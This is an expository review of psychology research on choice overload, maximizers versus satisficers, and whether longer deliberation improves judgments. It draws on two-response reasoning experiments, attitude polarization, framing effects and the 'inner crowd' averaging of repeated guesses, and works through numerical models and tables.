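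Publication bias is a greater problem for the second meta-analysis. According to Research Live's *New frontiers*, it covered 53 experiments from 21 articles, all of them published. Scheibehenne and colleagues used 13 journal articles and 16 unpublished manuscripts, and found that d was about 0.27 higher in the journal articles after allowing for other differences. A meta-analysis of published work alone could therefore find a small overload effect even if there were none on average. Some experiments may have gone unpublished because they were badly run, which can hide real effects, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

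Publication bias can also exaggerate how much the conditions matter. An experiment in which overload affects beginners but not experts makes a better article than one in which it affects nobody. If researchers try several conditions and write up only the one that worked, a meta-analysis of their articles will make that condition look more reliable than it is.

Zhang and Xu proposed that satisfaction rises with the number of options up to a peak and then falls, and that the peak comes later for some people and situations than for others. Suppose each extra option adds one point of satisfaction up to the peak and subtracts one point after it, and that the peak is at eight options for beginners and 16 for experts.

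| Options compared | Change for beginners | Change for experts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 6 | +4 | +4 |
| 8 and 16 | −8 | +8 |
| 20 and 24 | −4 | −4 |

Experiments disagree most when the sets they compare fall between the size that satisfies beginners most and the size that satisfies experts most. If both groups were most satisfied by the same size and differed only in how steeply satisfaction rose and fell around it, results would vary most for sets far from that size. If satisfaction only rose or only fell as sets grew, results would not vary most in a middle range.

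Zhang and Xu looked for this pattern in the data that Chernev and colleagues had used, excluding the experiments in which people chose between selections. They sorted the results by the average size of the two sets in each experiment and adjusted for the difference between the sizes. The results varied most at an average of 10 to 12 options and less on either side, as the theory of a moving peak predicts.

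Zhang and Xu make clever use of conflicting results, but their evidence is less conclusive than they suggest. They tested their method on simulated experiments with randomly chosen set sizes, whereas real experimenters choose sizes for a reason. The chocolate experiment that compared people with and without an ideal in mind used sets of four and 16, an average of ten. It was designed to produce opposite results in the two groups, so it may have added to the variation at ten only because its author picked those sizes. The data also came from published articles, so the method can't rule out publication bias.

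Experiments with several set sizes can find a peak more directly. Zhang and Xu describe one by Moser and colleagues (2017), in which 611 people chose from 12, 24, 40, 50, 60 or 72 chocolates on a shopping website. Satisfaction seemed to be highest between 24 and 50, though the evidence for a peak was only suggestive. If the peak is real, 24 options may be about right for chocolates on a website, even though 24 jams were far too many at Iyengar and Lepper's stall.

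### More sensitive tests

Dean, Ravindran and Stoye argue in *A Better Test of Choice Overload* (2022) that earlier experiments probably missed many cases of overload because their tests were too weak. Comparing how many people choose nothing can hide overload, because adding options helps some people find something they like while leading others to give up. Suppose 40 of 100 shoppers buy nothing from a stall with six jams. With 24 jams, 20 of those 40 find one they like, but 15 of the other 60 give up. Only 35 now buy nothing, so the comparison shows no overload even though overload put off 15 people.

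Dean and colleagues instead tested whether people's choices from different sets fit a model in which everyone picks their favorite option, though tastes may vary. In a new experiment, they found strong evidence of overload that the usual methods would probably have missed. If they are right, extra options may harm many people even when the average effect is near zero. The result does not imply that this harm outweighs the benefit to others, such as the 20 shoppers who found a jam they liked.

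Overload may also affect online shops. A 2024 article by Long and colleagues, as reported in UCLA Anderson Review, advises retailers to test how many product recommendations to show, because showing more is not always more profitable. One suggested reason is that people who expect to regret their choice may delay it or give up. But profit is the seller's criterion, and a shopper who buys nothing from a long list of recommendations may be no worse off.

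### Better-paid jobs and less satisfaction

Some people also search much longer than others before choosing. In the 1950s, the economist Herbert Simon distinguished maximizing, or looking for the best option, from satisficing, or taking the first one that is good enough. With 400 television channels, a maximizer checks them all and has little time left to watch anything, while a satisficer stops at the first acceptable programme.

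*Maximizing Versus Satisficing* (Schwartz, Ward and colleagues, 2002) presented a questionnaire that measures how strongly people tend to maximize. In seven samples, people who scored higher were less happy and less satisfied with their lives, and reported more regret and depression.

These people might still make better choices. Iyengar, Wells and Schwartz tested this in *Doing Better but Feeling Worse* (2006) by following students from 11 colleges and universities through their final year. In November 2001, 548 students who were starting to look for jobs answered questions about maximizing. Further surveys followed in February and May, but only 56% responded to the last one. The table compares students in the upper and lower halves of the maximizing scale.

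| | Maximizers | Satisficers |
|---|---|---|
| Average starting salary | $44,515 | $37,085 |
| Satisfaction with the job accepted, from 1 to 9 | 7.02 | 7.58 |
| Negative feelings in November, from 1 to 9 | 5.54 | 4.81 |
| Negative feelings in May, from 1 to 9 | 4.50 | 3.91 |
| Wished they had pursued more options, from 1 to 9 | 5.09 | 4.52 |

Maximizers earned 20% more than satisficers, and the difference remained after adjustment for grades, subject and university rank. But they did not receive significantly more interviews or offers. They were also less satisfied with their jobs, even compared with satisficers on the same salary.

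The maximizers' way of choosing was better judged by salary but worse judged by satisfaction. Neither criterion is obviously the right one. A satisficer may have knowingly turned down a higher salary for a job she expected to enjoy. A maximizer with a very good job may be dissatisfied only because he compares it with jobs he imagines. Iyengar and colleagues found that maximizers fantasized more about jobs they were not pursuing, and this partly explained their unhappiness during the search. *Maximizers versus satisficers* reports that maximizers also compare themselves more with people who are doing better.

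The maximizers were more likely than satisficers to wish they had pursued more options, so by their own later judgment they had searched too little, not too much.

It is also unclear whether searching made them unhappy. They already felt worse in November, when the search had barely begun, and the gap had not grown by May. They may simply be people who are hard to please. The questionnaire includes a question about whether people have trouble finding clothes they really love, which partly measures dissatisfaction, so some link with later dissatisfaction is to be expected. The study also cannot show that searching caused the higher salaries, since ambitious students may both maximize and prefer well-paid work.

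### From more options to more time

Deliberating longer gives a person more options and more time to consider them. Experiments on overload typically add options but not time, which may make a large difference.

Suppose Marta divides her time equally among all the coats in a shop and takes the one that seems best. How much she would really like each coat varies around an average with a standard deviation of 1. Her impressions are noisy, and the less time each coat gets, the noisier they are. If n is the number of coats, t is her total time in minutes and the variance of the noise is n/t, the coat she takes will on average be better than a typical coat by:

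V(n, t) = Eₙ / √(1 + n/t)

Eₙ is how far the best of n coats lies above the average, which is 1.27 for six coats and 1.95 for 24.

| Total time | Value of her choice from 6 coats | Value of her choice from 24 coats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| 4 minutes | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 16 minutes | 1.08 | 1.23 |

With one minute, Marta chooses worse from 24 coats than from six because she can only glance at each, but with 16 minutes she chooses better from 24. Her choices improve with time in both columns, so in this model overload is a reason to think longer or look at fewer coats. Her choice would improve from 0.48 to 0.74 even if she went from six coats in one minute to 24 in four.

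The model leaves out regret, frustration and the difficulty of keeping 24 coats in mind, and extra time may not remove these problems. Hu, Meng and He found in *Choice overload interferes early processing and necessitates late compensation* that, even without time pressure, people evaluated larger sets more negatively and were more inclined to avoid choosing. The pencil experiment also suggests that a large set is more troublesome when people have to weigh six features instead of one. Deliberation turns up new considerations, so a person choosing a coat could face the same problem as they think of more things that matter.

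People who deliberate longer usually think of new options and considerations a few at a time, and can reject some before finding others, whereas shoppers at the jam stall faced all 24 jams at once. Choice overload is therefore weak evidence that longer deliberation makes choices worse, and the few experiments that varied time as well as options suggest the opposite. Inbar and colleagues (2008) found that a larger set of chocolates reduced satisfaction and increased regret only when people felt rushed, and Haynes (2009) found overload only when he limited the time for choosing.

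## The case that deliberation mostly defends the first answer

A shopper may like a coat within a minute and spend the next ten finding reasons to buy it, without considering any others. The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber think much solitary reasoning works like this. In *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011), they argued that reasoning evolved mainly to help people persuade others and judge what others tell them. Persuading someone takes arguments for one's own side, so it is useful to find those first. In a discussion, whoever disagrees will supply the objections, but a person thinking alone has nobody to do this and hears only one side.

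Trouche, Johansson, Hall and Mercier tested part of this theory in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2016). People solved short logic problems and gave an argument for each answer. Then they judged arguments presented as those of other people who had answered differently, but one was their own. Among those who didn't notice, more than half rejected the argument they had given minutes earlier, and they were more likely to reject it if it was wrong. People can apparently spot bad arguments but check their own less strictly.

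If deliberation mostly defends an answer, people must already have one when they start deliberating. *People use less information than they think to make up their minds* reports that people judge colleagues, possible spouses, political candidates and new foods on far less information than they expect to need. They also pay too much for long trials and decision aids, because they have usually made up their minds before the extra information arrives. Many participants in the car and apartment experiments also seem to have decided while they were still reading.

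### A fast answer and a slow one

Psychologists study what deliberation adds by asking people the same question twice. In this two-response method, people first answer as fast as they can, often under a deadline and while holding something else in memory. Then they see the question again and can think for as long as they like.

Bago and De Neys (2017), in *Fast logic?*, used the method to test a common theory of reasoning errors. According to this theory, people first think of a tempting wrong answer and get the problem right only by correcting it. In one kind of problem, a group consists of 995 accountants and five clowns. Person L, a randomly chosen member, is funny. Is L more likely to be a clown or an accountant?

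Most people answer "clown." But if all five clowns and one in ten accountants are funny, the group includes about 100 funny accountants, and L is about 20 times as likely to be one of them as to be a clown. "Clown" would be the better answer only if fewer than about one accountant in 200 were funny.

Other problems asked whether a conclusion follows from two statements. One example is "All flowers need water. Roses need water. Therefore, roses are flowers." The conclusion is true, which tempts people to accept the argument, but it doesn't follow from the two statements, since cows also need water and aren't flowers.

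Bago and De Neys ran four experiments with 419 people. In one, they only told people to give the first answer that came to mind. In another, they set a deadline of three seconds, because a separate group had needed almost that long just to read the question and click on an answer. In a third, people had to remember a pattern of four dots while they gave the first answer. The last experiment combined the deadline with the dots, which people had to remember until they had given both answers. The table shows the average results for the problems with a tempting wrong answer.

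| First and second answers | Clown-type problems | Logic problems |
|---|---|---|
| Right both times | 30% | 42% |
| Wrong both times | 57% | 48% |
| Wrong, then right | 10% | 6% |
| Right, then wrong | 3% | 4% |

People kept their first answer about nine times in ten. Reconsidering raised accuracy from 33% to 40% on the clown-type problems, but by only about two percentage points on the logic problems. People corrected about 15% of their wrong first answers on the clown-type problems and changed about 10% of their right ones to wrong.

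The correct answers were harder to reconcile with the common theory. Most people who ended with the right answer had started with it (75% on the clown-type problems and 88% on the logic problems). Deadlines and dots did not make correct first answers less common. People were not just guessing, since they did much better on versions of the problems without a tempting wrong answer. *Single-Heuristic Reasoning* (2023) describes the same general pattern in later research, where time pressure and mental load reduce correct answers only slightly, and most people who answer correctly after rethinking have not changed their minds.

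These results support the claim that people answer early and rarely change their answer, but they don't show that people spend the extra time defending it. Someone who gave the right answer has no mistake to correct, and someone who thinks the answer is obvious may just click on it again. Bago and De Neys found that people who kept their answers were confident from the start and rethought them only briefly, while those who changed their answers had been less sure and took longer. As with the slow chess moves, this difference doesn't show what would happen if everyone had to think longer, because people with doubts choose to take more time.

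The method may also make second thoughts look more useful than they normally are, because the first answers are unusually hasty. Isler and Yilmaz used it with their trick puzzles and compared the second answers with answers from people who responded only once, without special instructions. The second answers contained fewer errors than the first (d = 0.26), but no fewer than the single answers. In a modified version of the procedure, they contained more errors than the single answers. So the extra time may only have corrected errors caused by hurrying.

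De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, argues that intuition can produce any kind of answer that deliberation can. In his model, a problem can produce several intuitions at once, and people deliberate when two of them are about equally strong. For example, when asked whether L is an accountant or a clown, someone who has used probabilities for years may feel at once that L is probably an accountant. Someone who feels strongly that L is a clown will see no reason to think further.

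If this is right, training should improve people's first answers as well as their second. *Debiasing System 1* (Boissin, Caparos and colleagues, 2022) tested this in four two-response studies that gave people short explanations of the logic behind such problems. The training made their first answers more logical, rather than only helping them correct mistakes afterwards. *Adieu Bias* (2024) reports similar effects on French speakers' intuitions, with problems that included the bat and ball. Extra time adds little on these problems, whether or not a person understands the principle.

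### Three minutes of thought about an opinion

Experiments on attitudes provide better evidence that deliberation reinforces a first answer. In the 1970s the psychologist Abraham Tesser found that simply thinking about something tends to make people's opinions of it more extreme. In a 1973 experiment he ran with Sadler, people with a likeable or an unlikeable partner either thought about him or did something distracting. Compared with the distracted group, those who thought about a likeable partner liked him more, and those who thought about an unlikeable partner liked him less.

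Tesser and Conlee (1975) varied how much time people had to think. Their attitudes became steadily more extreme as the time increased from 30 to 90 seconds, and the change was even larger between 90 and 180 seconds. They received no new information, so the change came from their own thinking.

Tesser's explanation is that people make their thoughts fit together. Someone who likes a colleague recalls that he is punctual and helpful, and may decide that his blunt remarks are just honesty. Downing, Judd and Brauer (1992) suspected that people also silently repeat their verdict as they think, and that repeating an opinion makes it more extreme. If so, an opinion may become more extreme even when the person finds no new reasons for it.

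The effect seems to vary from person to person. Rodriguez (2016), in *Self-Monitoring and Attitude Polarization*, gave people 60 or 180 seconds to list their beliefs about capital punishment. The longer period made opinions more extreme mainly among people who don't adapt much to the people around them, and who may therefore care more about being consistent. But the difference between them and people who adapt more was only marginally reliable. People who fear being wrong think more about points against their own view, which can make them more moderate.

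*A self-validation perspective on the mere thought effect* (Tormala, Leone and Clarkson, 2011) reports that the effect can reverse if people have too much time to think. In the first of three experiments, people with more time had more extreme attitudes, partly because they were more confident in their thoughts. In the second, too much time made attitudes less extreme again, and changes in confidence accounted for this as well. The third linked the reversal to how hard it was to come up with thoughts. People who struggle to find another reason may take that as a sign that their case is weak.

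This is one of the few direct tests in which the measured outcome rises with thinking time and then falls. But that outcome is how extreme an attitude is, not how good it is. If someone has become unreasonably hostile to a colleague after three minutes of thought, a milder opinion after ten is an improvement.

A simple model shows how this could happen even without a loss of confidence. Suppose Omar supports capital punishment and could think of six arguments for it and six equally good ones against it. The arguments for it come to mind more easily. Each minute he recalls half of the remaining arguments for it, but only a fifth of those against it. After t minutes, the lead of the arguments for it is:

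L(t) = 6 × (0.8^t − 0.5^t)

| Minutes | Arguments for | Arguments against | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 5.8 | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 5.4 | 0.6 |

Omar's view is most one-sided after about two and a half minutes. If he continues, he runs out of arguments for his side but still finds arguments against it, so his bias delays a balanced view without preventing it. However, if he stops when he feels most certain, he stops when his view is most one-sided. The model also assumes that he keeps looking for arguments on both sides and takes those against him seriously, which the experiment by Trouche and colleagues gives some reason to doubt.

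The rise in polarization in the first few minutes is still worrying. If a question has a right answer, and thinking makes supporters more favourable and opponents more hostile, at least one group must be moving away from that answer. This argument doesn't apply to matters of taste, where two people can both be right to feel more strongly.

People who think about evidence may wrongly believe that it has made them more certain of their opinions. In a 1979 experiment, Lord, Ross and Lepper gave supporters and opponents of capital punishment two studies with conflicting results. Both groups said afterwards that they held their original views more strongly. But, as *I Am Right, You Are Wrong* points out, Lord and colleagues asked people how their attitudes had changed but did not measure the attitudes themselves after the reading. Later experiments found the same pattern in what people reported,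 but their measured attitudes became slightly more moderate, if they changed at all.

### Do better reasoners disagree more about politics?

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale who studies how people judge risks, has argued that skilled reasoners are especially good at defending the views of their political group. If so, better reasoning would increase disagreement about politics. In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, Kahan and colleagues tested this with 1,111 Americans and some invented data. Some people saw the results of a trial of a skin cream:

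| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

Of the people who used the cream, 75% got better, compared with 84% of those who did not, but the large number in the top left corner of the table makes the cream look effective. Other participants saw the same numbers in a table about whether crime had fallen in cities that banned carrying concealed handguns. Some versions of each table supported the opposite conclusion.

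People who were good with numbers did better on the skin cream problem. On the handgun problem, their skill helped mainly when the right answer suited their politics. They were about 45 percentage points more likely to get it right when the answer suited their politics than when it didn't. Among people with weak number skills, the gap was about 25 points.

Attempts to repeat this finding have had mixed results. Ballarini and Sloman (2017) did not find it, but Kahan and Peters replied that year with a replication that did. A preregistered replication by Persson and colleagues (2021) did not find that people with better number skills were more biased. Nor did Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), using a large sample chosen to represent the US population. The evidence now leans against the claim that skill increases the bias, though political bias itself may still be common.

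Even if Kahan's finding were solid, it would not show that thinking longer makes people more partisan. Numeracy is a lasting ability, and people who have more of it also differ in education and in how closely they follow politics, so they may have stronger opinions because they have read more.

People's earlier beliefs also complicate the matter, because it is sensible to doubt a surprising result more than an expected one. Someone whose bathroom scales show half their usual weight should doubt the scales. Similarly, a Democrat and a Republican may judge the same study differently because they started with different beliefs about guns, even if neither cares which party benefits.

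*Reasoning about climate change* (2023) tries to separate these explanations. People rated how much they agreed with arguments about climate change, from 0 to 100. Some rated each argument quickly, then again after thinking for as long as they wanted. Better reasoners looked more politically divided, but their earlier beliefs about climate change accounted for this. More thinking brought people's ratings closer to their earlier beliefs, and it did not increase the influence of their party once the analysis controlled for those beliefs.

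This result partly supports Mercier and Sperber, since people used deliberation to fit new arguments to what they already thought. But a person whose beliefs are mostly true should do that too. Thinking longer is risky for people whose beliefs are mostly false, because it could make them reject good arguments more consistently.

### Deliberation that corrects mistakes

Bago, Rand and Pennycook found a clearer benefit from deliberation in *Fake News, Fast and Slow* (2020). They showed 1,635 people true and false political news headlines and asked whether each was accurate. One group answered first under time pressure and mental load, then again without either constraint. Another group answered only once, without the constraints.

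People believed the false headlines less after they had time to think, while their belief in the true ones did not change. The group that answered once also believed false headlines less than the other group did in its hurried first answers. The gap between the parties was the same before and after deliberation. If people had used the time to defend their party, that gap should have widened, because they would have believed headlines that suited their party more and the others less.

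Accuracy is a better criterion here than extremity, because someone can check whether a headline is true. Deliberation may also be especially likely to help with false headlines, because many are absurd and people often know something that conflicts with them. A reader who pauses over a report that the Pope has endorsed a candidate may remember that popes don't endorse candidates.

Deliberation can also improve choices about money. In *Time Is Money*, Krava, Ayal and Hochman (2021) told 98 students to decide either within five seconds or after at least 30 seconds. One task was to choose between two lotteries. In one pair, the first lottery had an 80% chance of paying 19.25 shekels and a 20% chance of paying 0.50, an average of 15.50. The second paid 10 or 8 shekels with the same chances, an average of 9.60. Students with more time chose the lottery with the higher average 74% of the time,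 against 56% for those who had to hurry. They also scored higher on questions about loans and other everyday financial decisions, 81% against 71%.

These differences are fairly large, but the experiment varied more than time. Krava and colleagues told the hurried students that research had shown intuition to be best, and told the others that it had shown logic to be best. In a second experiment, the advantage of deliberation disappeared when people made repeated decisions and could learn from the results. This fits the training studies, since practice can improve a quick answer.

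### Moving away from the dominant response

Martiny-Huenger, Bieleke and colleagues (2020), in *Deliberation decreases the likelihood of expressing dominant responses*, propose that the response that comes to mind most readily, the dominant response, loses strength if a person doesn't act on it at once, which gives other responses time to catch up. They predict that deliberation therefore makes people less likely to do the first thing that occurs to them, even if they don't reason well. This helps if the first response is poor and does harm if it is good.

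Some of the evidence comes from experiments in which children aged three and four see a picture of the sun and have to say "night". Most children want to say "day", but they make fewer mistakes if they have to wait a few seconds before answering. In a similar experiment, waiting helped even when the experimenters distracted them, so the children probably weren't using the time to work out the answer.

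Martiny-Huenger and colleagues tested adults with choices about land. In one, a person who owns 20 hectares must either lose 16 for certain or take a gamble with a 30% chance of losing four and a 70% chance of losing everything. Other choices describe the same possible outcomes as gains for a person who starts with nothing. People took the gamble in 54% to 58% of the choices about losses and 41% to 44% of those about gains. Psychologists call this difference a framing effect, and Martiny-Huenger and colleagues treat the urge to avoid a loss as the dominant response.

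In three studies with a total of 175 people, some participants memorised a plan to think carefully whenever they had to decide, while others planned to decide quickly or had no plan. Those who planned to think carefully showed a smaller framing effect in all three studies, but they were no better at choosing the option worth more on average. In the example, the gamble is worth 4.8 hectares on average and the certain option is worth four. The careful planners moved away from their first impulse but did not use the numbers more.

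Krava and colleagues, by contrast, found that students chose more valuable lotteries when they thought longer. Thinking time may explain the difference. In the first land study, careful thinkers took about 9.5 seconds per choice and quick ones 5.6, and even 9.5 seconds may be too little to calculate average values.

In the second land study, people with a plan to think carefully took no longer than people without one, about 8.5 seconds in both groups, yet their framing effect was smaller. This is also a problem for the theory itself, because a delay can't explain the difference. The plan may have changed how people thought, or the result may be due to chance, since each group had only about 25 people.

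It is also hard to know in advance which response is dominant. In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to split some money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Martiny-Huenger and colleagues treat rejecting an unfair offer as the dominant response because earlier research links such rejections to emotion. People also reject fewer unfair offers after a delay, as the theory predicts. But Krava and colleagues cite an experiment in which people accepted more unfair offers when they followed their gut, which suggests accepting was dominant there. Unless researchers can establish which response is dominant before they see the results, the theory can explain almost any outcome.

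### Where the accounts disagree

Each column of the table takes one account on its own and shows which findings it predicts.

| Finding | Deliberation defends the first answer | Deliberation corrects mistakes | Deliberation weakens the dominant response |
|---|---|---|---|
| People rarely change an answer when they rethink it | Yes | No | Only with an extra assumption |
| Opinions become more extreme over three minutes | Yes | No | No |
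| Belief falls for false headlines but not for true ones | No | Yes | No |
| Careful thinkers show a smaller framing effect | No | Yes | Yes |
| People who list their reasons choose less satisfying posters | No | No | Yes |
| A forced wait does not help with trick puzzles | Yes | No | No |

Martiny-Huenger and colleagues add the assumption that the second question in a two-response experiment is a new decision about whether to keep the first answer or switch, and that keeping it is the dominant response. This is plausible, but it makes the account harder to test, because both switching and not switching can support it.

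Mercier and Sperber argue that people who reason about a choice prefer the option that is easiest to justify, which could be a humorous poster even for someone who likes Monet better. The poster result is therefore compatible with their wider theory, but the women who switched were not defending their first preference.

The dominant-response account does not easily explain the headline results. If people's first impulse is to believe what they read, a delay should make them doubt true headlines as well as false ones. The delay made them doubt only the false ones, so they must have used something they knew. The account also does not easily explain why a forced wait did not help with the trick puzzles, where the tempting answer is always wrong. Perhaps the tempting answer does not fade if people keep it in mind while they wait.

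To help decide between the accounts, Martiny-Huenger and colleagues suggest an experiment that gives people who have already answered either a short or a long time to rethink. They expect more people to switch with the longer time. If people mainly defend their answers, extra time should make little difference or make them more stubborn. The experimenters would also need to count how many of the abandoned answers had been right, because people who switch more often are not necessarily correcting mistakes.

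## Which errors a person can remove by thinking again

Much of the disagreement about deliberation is over which kind of error people make. Random error varies from one attempt to the next, while systematic error recurs in the same direction. Suppose someone guesses a friend's weight three times and says 68, 74 and 71 kilos, but the friend weighs 80. The differences among the guesses are random error, which would average out over more guesses. The guesses are also about nine kilos too low on average, and this systematic error would remain however many guesses of the same kind the person made.

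People who expect steady gains from longer thinking usually assume that the errors are random. Ana's impressions of the two jobs are noisy but right on average, so she can get as close to certainty as she likes by thinking longer. Mercier and Sperber describe systematic error, since a person who looks only for arguments on one side makes the same mistake however long they look. Each view can be right about different questions. Researchers estimate how much of people's error is random by asking the same person the same question more than once.

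### Asking oneself twice

In 2008 the psychologists Edward Vul and Hal Pashler asked people eight questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. They unexpectedly asked for a second, different answer to each question, either immediately or three weeks later. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone. Psychologists call this the wisdom of the inner crowd, because the average of many people's guesses also tends to be more accurate than most of the individual guesses.

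*Measuring the crowd within again* (Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues, 2014) reports a preregistered replication with Belgian students. The table gives the mean squared error, which is the average squared distance from the right answer, with distances measured in percentage points.

| | First guess | Second guess | Average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, at once (255 people) | 555 | 638 | 508 |
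| Original, three weeks later (173) | 542 | 610 | 447 |
| Replication, at once (471) | 589 | 615 | 541 |
| Replication, three weeks later (140) | 517 | 589 | 467 |

The gains are modest. An error of 555 corresponds to a typical miss of about 24 points, and one of 508 to about 22.5. Simply replacing the first guess with the second would have reduced accuracy. The second guesses were worse in all four groups, perhaps partly because people had to change their answer.

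Averaging helps because errors partly cancel. Suppose the right answer is 32%, and a person guesses 20% and then 40%. The squared errors are 144 and 64, or 104 on average, but the average guess of 30% has a squared error of only 4. For any two guesses x₁ and x₂:

average of the squared errors − squared error of the average = ((x₁ − x₂)/2)²

The average of a person's two guesses is always more accurate than the two guesses are on average, and the gain grows with the distance between them. The average can still be less accurate than the first guess if the second is much worse.

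A delay should increase the gain by making the guesses differ more. Someone who answers again immediately remembers the first answer and the thinking behind it, but after three weeks they may think of other facts. In the original experiment, the delay doubled the gain over the first guess, from 47 to 95. In the replication, it made almost no difference to that gain (48 and 50), although the gain over the second guess grew. This comparison is rough because the two groups in the replication came from different pools of students.

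### Guessing the number of pearls

A Dutch casino chain collected far more data of this kind without intending to. In the last seven weeks of 2013, 2014 and 2015, Holland Casino invited visitors to guess how many small objects were in a large transparent champagne glass, for a prize of €100,000. The glass held 12,564 objects the first year, 23,363 the second and 22,186 the third. The three contests produced about 1.2 million guesses in total. Roughly 160,000 people played each year, and about 60,000 of them guessed more than once. In *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, van Dolder and van den Assem (2018) used these guesses to compare averaging one person's guesses with averaging guesses from different people.

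They measured errors on a logarithmic scale, so that guessing half the true number counts as much as guessing double. In 2013, the mean squared error was 3.12 for first guesses, 2.73 for second guesses and 2.47 for the average of the two. A typical first guess was wrong by a factor of about six, and a typical average by a factor of about five. Results were similar in the other years.

Van Dolder and van den Assem calculated how many different people's guesses must be averaged to match the accuracy of averaging one person's repeated guesses. Five guesses by one person were worth the guesses of 1.44 to 1.66 people, and ten were worth 1.63 to 1.96. They extrapolated that an endless series would be worth 1.59 to 2.06. Part of this gain came from players improving as they went along, and without that improvement an endless series would be worth the guesses of only about one and a half people.

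Averaging two guesses helped more when players waited between them. It reduced the squared error by 16% to 18% if they entered both guesses at the same time, and by about 30% if the guesses were more than five weeks apart. The correlation between the two guesses fell from over 0.8 to about 0.5. But the players chose when to guess again, and those who came back weeks later may differ from those who entered several guesses at once. Even for players whose guesses were typically more than six days apart, averaging an endless series of one player's guesses would be no more accurate than averaging single guesses from about two and a half people.

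A survey of readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten gave a similar result for a single question, the distance from Paris to Moscow. *Crowds Are Wise (And One's A Crowd)* reports that the 6,942 respondents were off by 918 km on their first guess and 967 km on their second. Averaging a person's two guesses gave an error of 916 km, while averaging the guesses of two different people gave 714 km. With another common way of averaging, combining a person's own guesses did slightly worse than using the first alone, so this one question is weak evidence that the small gain is real. The evidence for the benefit of a second person is much clearer.

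### What averaging leaves behind

Van Dolder and van den Assem explain their results by dividing each guess's error into three parts. The first is a bias that everyone shares, b. The second is a stable personal bias, which differs between people with a variance of τ². The third is momentary noise with a variance of σ², which changes from guess to guess. If these parts are independent, the expected squared error of the average of T guesses by one person is:

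b² + τ² + σ²/T

Only the last term contains T. A person who guesses again draws new noise but brings the same biases. With N people who guess once each, the error is b² + (τ² + σ²)/N, because their personal biases also cancel. Suppose b² is 4, and τ² and σ² are both 9:

| Number of guesses | All from one person | Each from a different person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 22 |
| 2 | 17.5 | 13 |
| 10 | 13.9 | 5.8 |
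| Endless | 13 | 4 |

In this example, the average of single guesses from two people is as accurate as the average of an endless series of guesses from one person. In general, an endless series from one person is as accurate as the average of single guesses from 1 + σ²/τ² people. The numbers are invented, but the equal variances are close to what the casino data imply for guesses many weeks apart. When guesses are closer together, some of the momentary noise carries over from one to the next, and averaging can't remove the noise they share.

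Even a very large crowd cannot remove the shared bias. The geometric mean of all the casino players' guesses, which limits the influence of wild guesses, was 19% too low in 2013, 32% too low in 2014 and 86% too high in 2015.

How much of a person's error can be removed by thinking again depends on the task. Carragher and Hancock (2026), in *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, tested people three times on whether two photographs showed the same person. Combining a person's own answers improved accuracy, and three answers were better than two, but combining different people's answers helped more. They also describe an earlier experiment in which people took such a test on three consecutive days. Accuracy was about 90% each day, but people got only 75% to 80% of the pairs right on all three days. That figure would have been 90% if they had always failed on the same pairs and about 73% if their mistakes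 had been purely random, so most of the mistakes were apparently the kind that another look can fix.

### Second guesses that start from the first

The formula assumes that each guess is a fresh attempt, but people who reconsider often start from their existing answer and ask how it might be wrong. Gaertig and Simmons (2021), in *The Psychology of Second Guesses*, tested the effect of doing this in nine experiments with 8,465 people. Most questions were about other participants, such as what percentage preferred politics to sports. Everyone saw their first guess again and had to give a different one. Before doing so, half had to say whether their first guess was too high or too low.

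In the first five experiments, that question reduced how often the average beat the first guess, for example from 55% to 49% in the second experiment, even though it makes people look for their mistake. Gaertig and Simmons found that the question made people more likely to move further from the middle of the scale. This usually did harm, because about three-quarters of the first guesses were already too extreme.

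In the sixth experiment, they therefore added questions with extreme answers, such as what percentage of people have swum with sharks (6%) or own a television (95%). The table shows how often the average was more accurate than the first guess.

| | Guessed again | Chose a direction, then guessed again |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate right answers | 50.9% | 47.9% |
| Extreme right answers | 53.1% | 57.9% |

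The same shift towards the extremes helped where first guesses tended to be too moderate. These percentages measure how often the average was better, not by how much, so a figure below 50% doesn't necessarily mean that averaging increased the total error.

Looking for the direction of one's mistake can backfire. If the right answer is 50 and the first guess is 45, averaging the two guesses improves on the first only if the second is between 45 and 65. A fresh guess will often fall in that range, because a first guess that happened to be low will usually be followed by a higher one. Someone who doesn't know which way they erred and picks a direction at random will go the wrong way half the time, and will sometimes go too far even when the direction is right.

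Even without the extra question, first guesses were significantly more accurate than second ones in five of the nine experiments. If people had guessed afresh, both would have been equally accurate. People may therefore gain less from ordinary reconsideration than the formula suggests.

Making the second guess differ more from the first does not reliably improve the average of the two. In *Disagreeing Perspectives Enhance Inner-Crowd Wisdom for Difficult (but Not Easy) Questions*, Van de Calseyde and Efendić (2025) told some people to make their second guess as a friend who often disagrees with them would. The correlation between the two guesses fell from about 0.75 to 0.33. This improved the average on hard questions but worsened it on easy ones, where the first guess was already close and taking the friend's perspective moved people away from the right answer. The researchers ranked the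 questions by difficulty after seeing everyone's errors, which a person deciding whether to use this method can't do.

### Practice removes what repetition leaves

In *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected* (Fiechter and Kornell, 2021), people saw between 50 and 100 asterisks for two seconds and guessed the number. They did this 60 times, with ten different arrangements of each number. In a second experiment, another group first did 12 practice rounds and learned the right answer after each. The table converts the estimates from both experiments into typical percentage errors. The figures for unlimited guesses are extrapolated from ten guesses.

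| | One guess | Endless guesses by one person | Guesses by endless people |
|---|---|---|---|
| No practice | 37% | 30% | 21% |
| 12 practice rounds | 16% | 14% | 5% |

Practised people gave nearly the same answer each time, and Fiechter and Kornell concluded that averaging their own guesses no longer helped them. That may be slightly too strong, because the test compared no gain with gains that were mostly several times larger than even the unpractised group's, and could easily have missed a small one. Averaging in other people's guesses still helped a lot, so much of the remaining error was stable personal bias.

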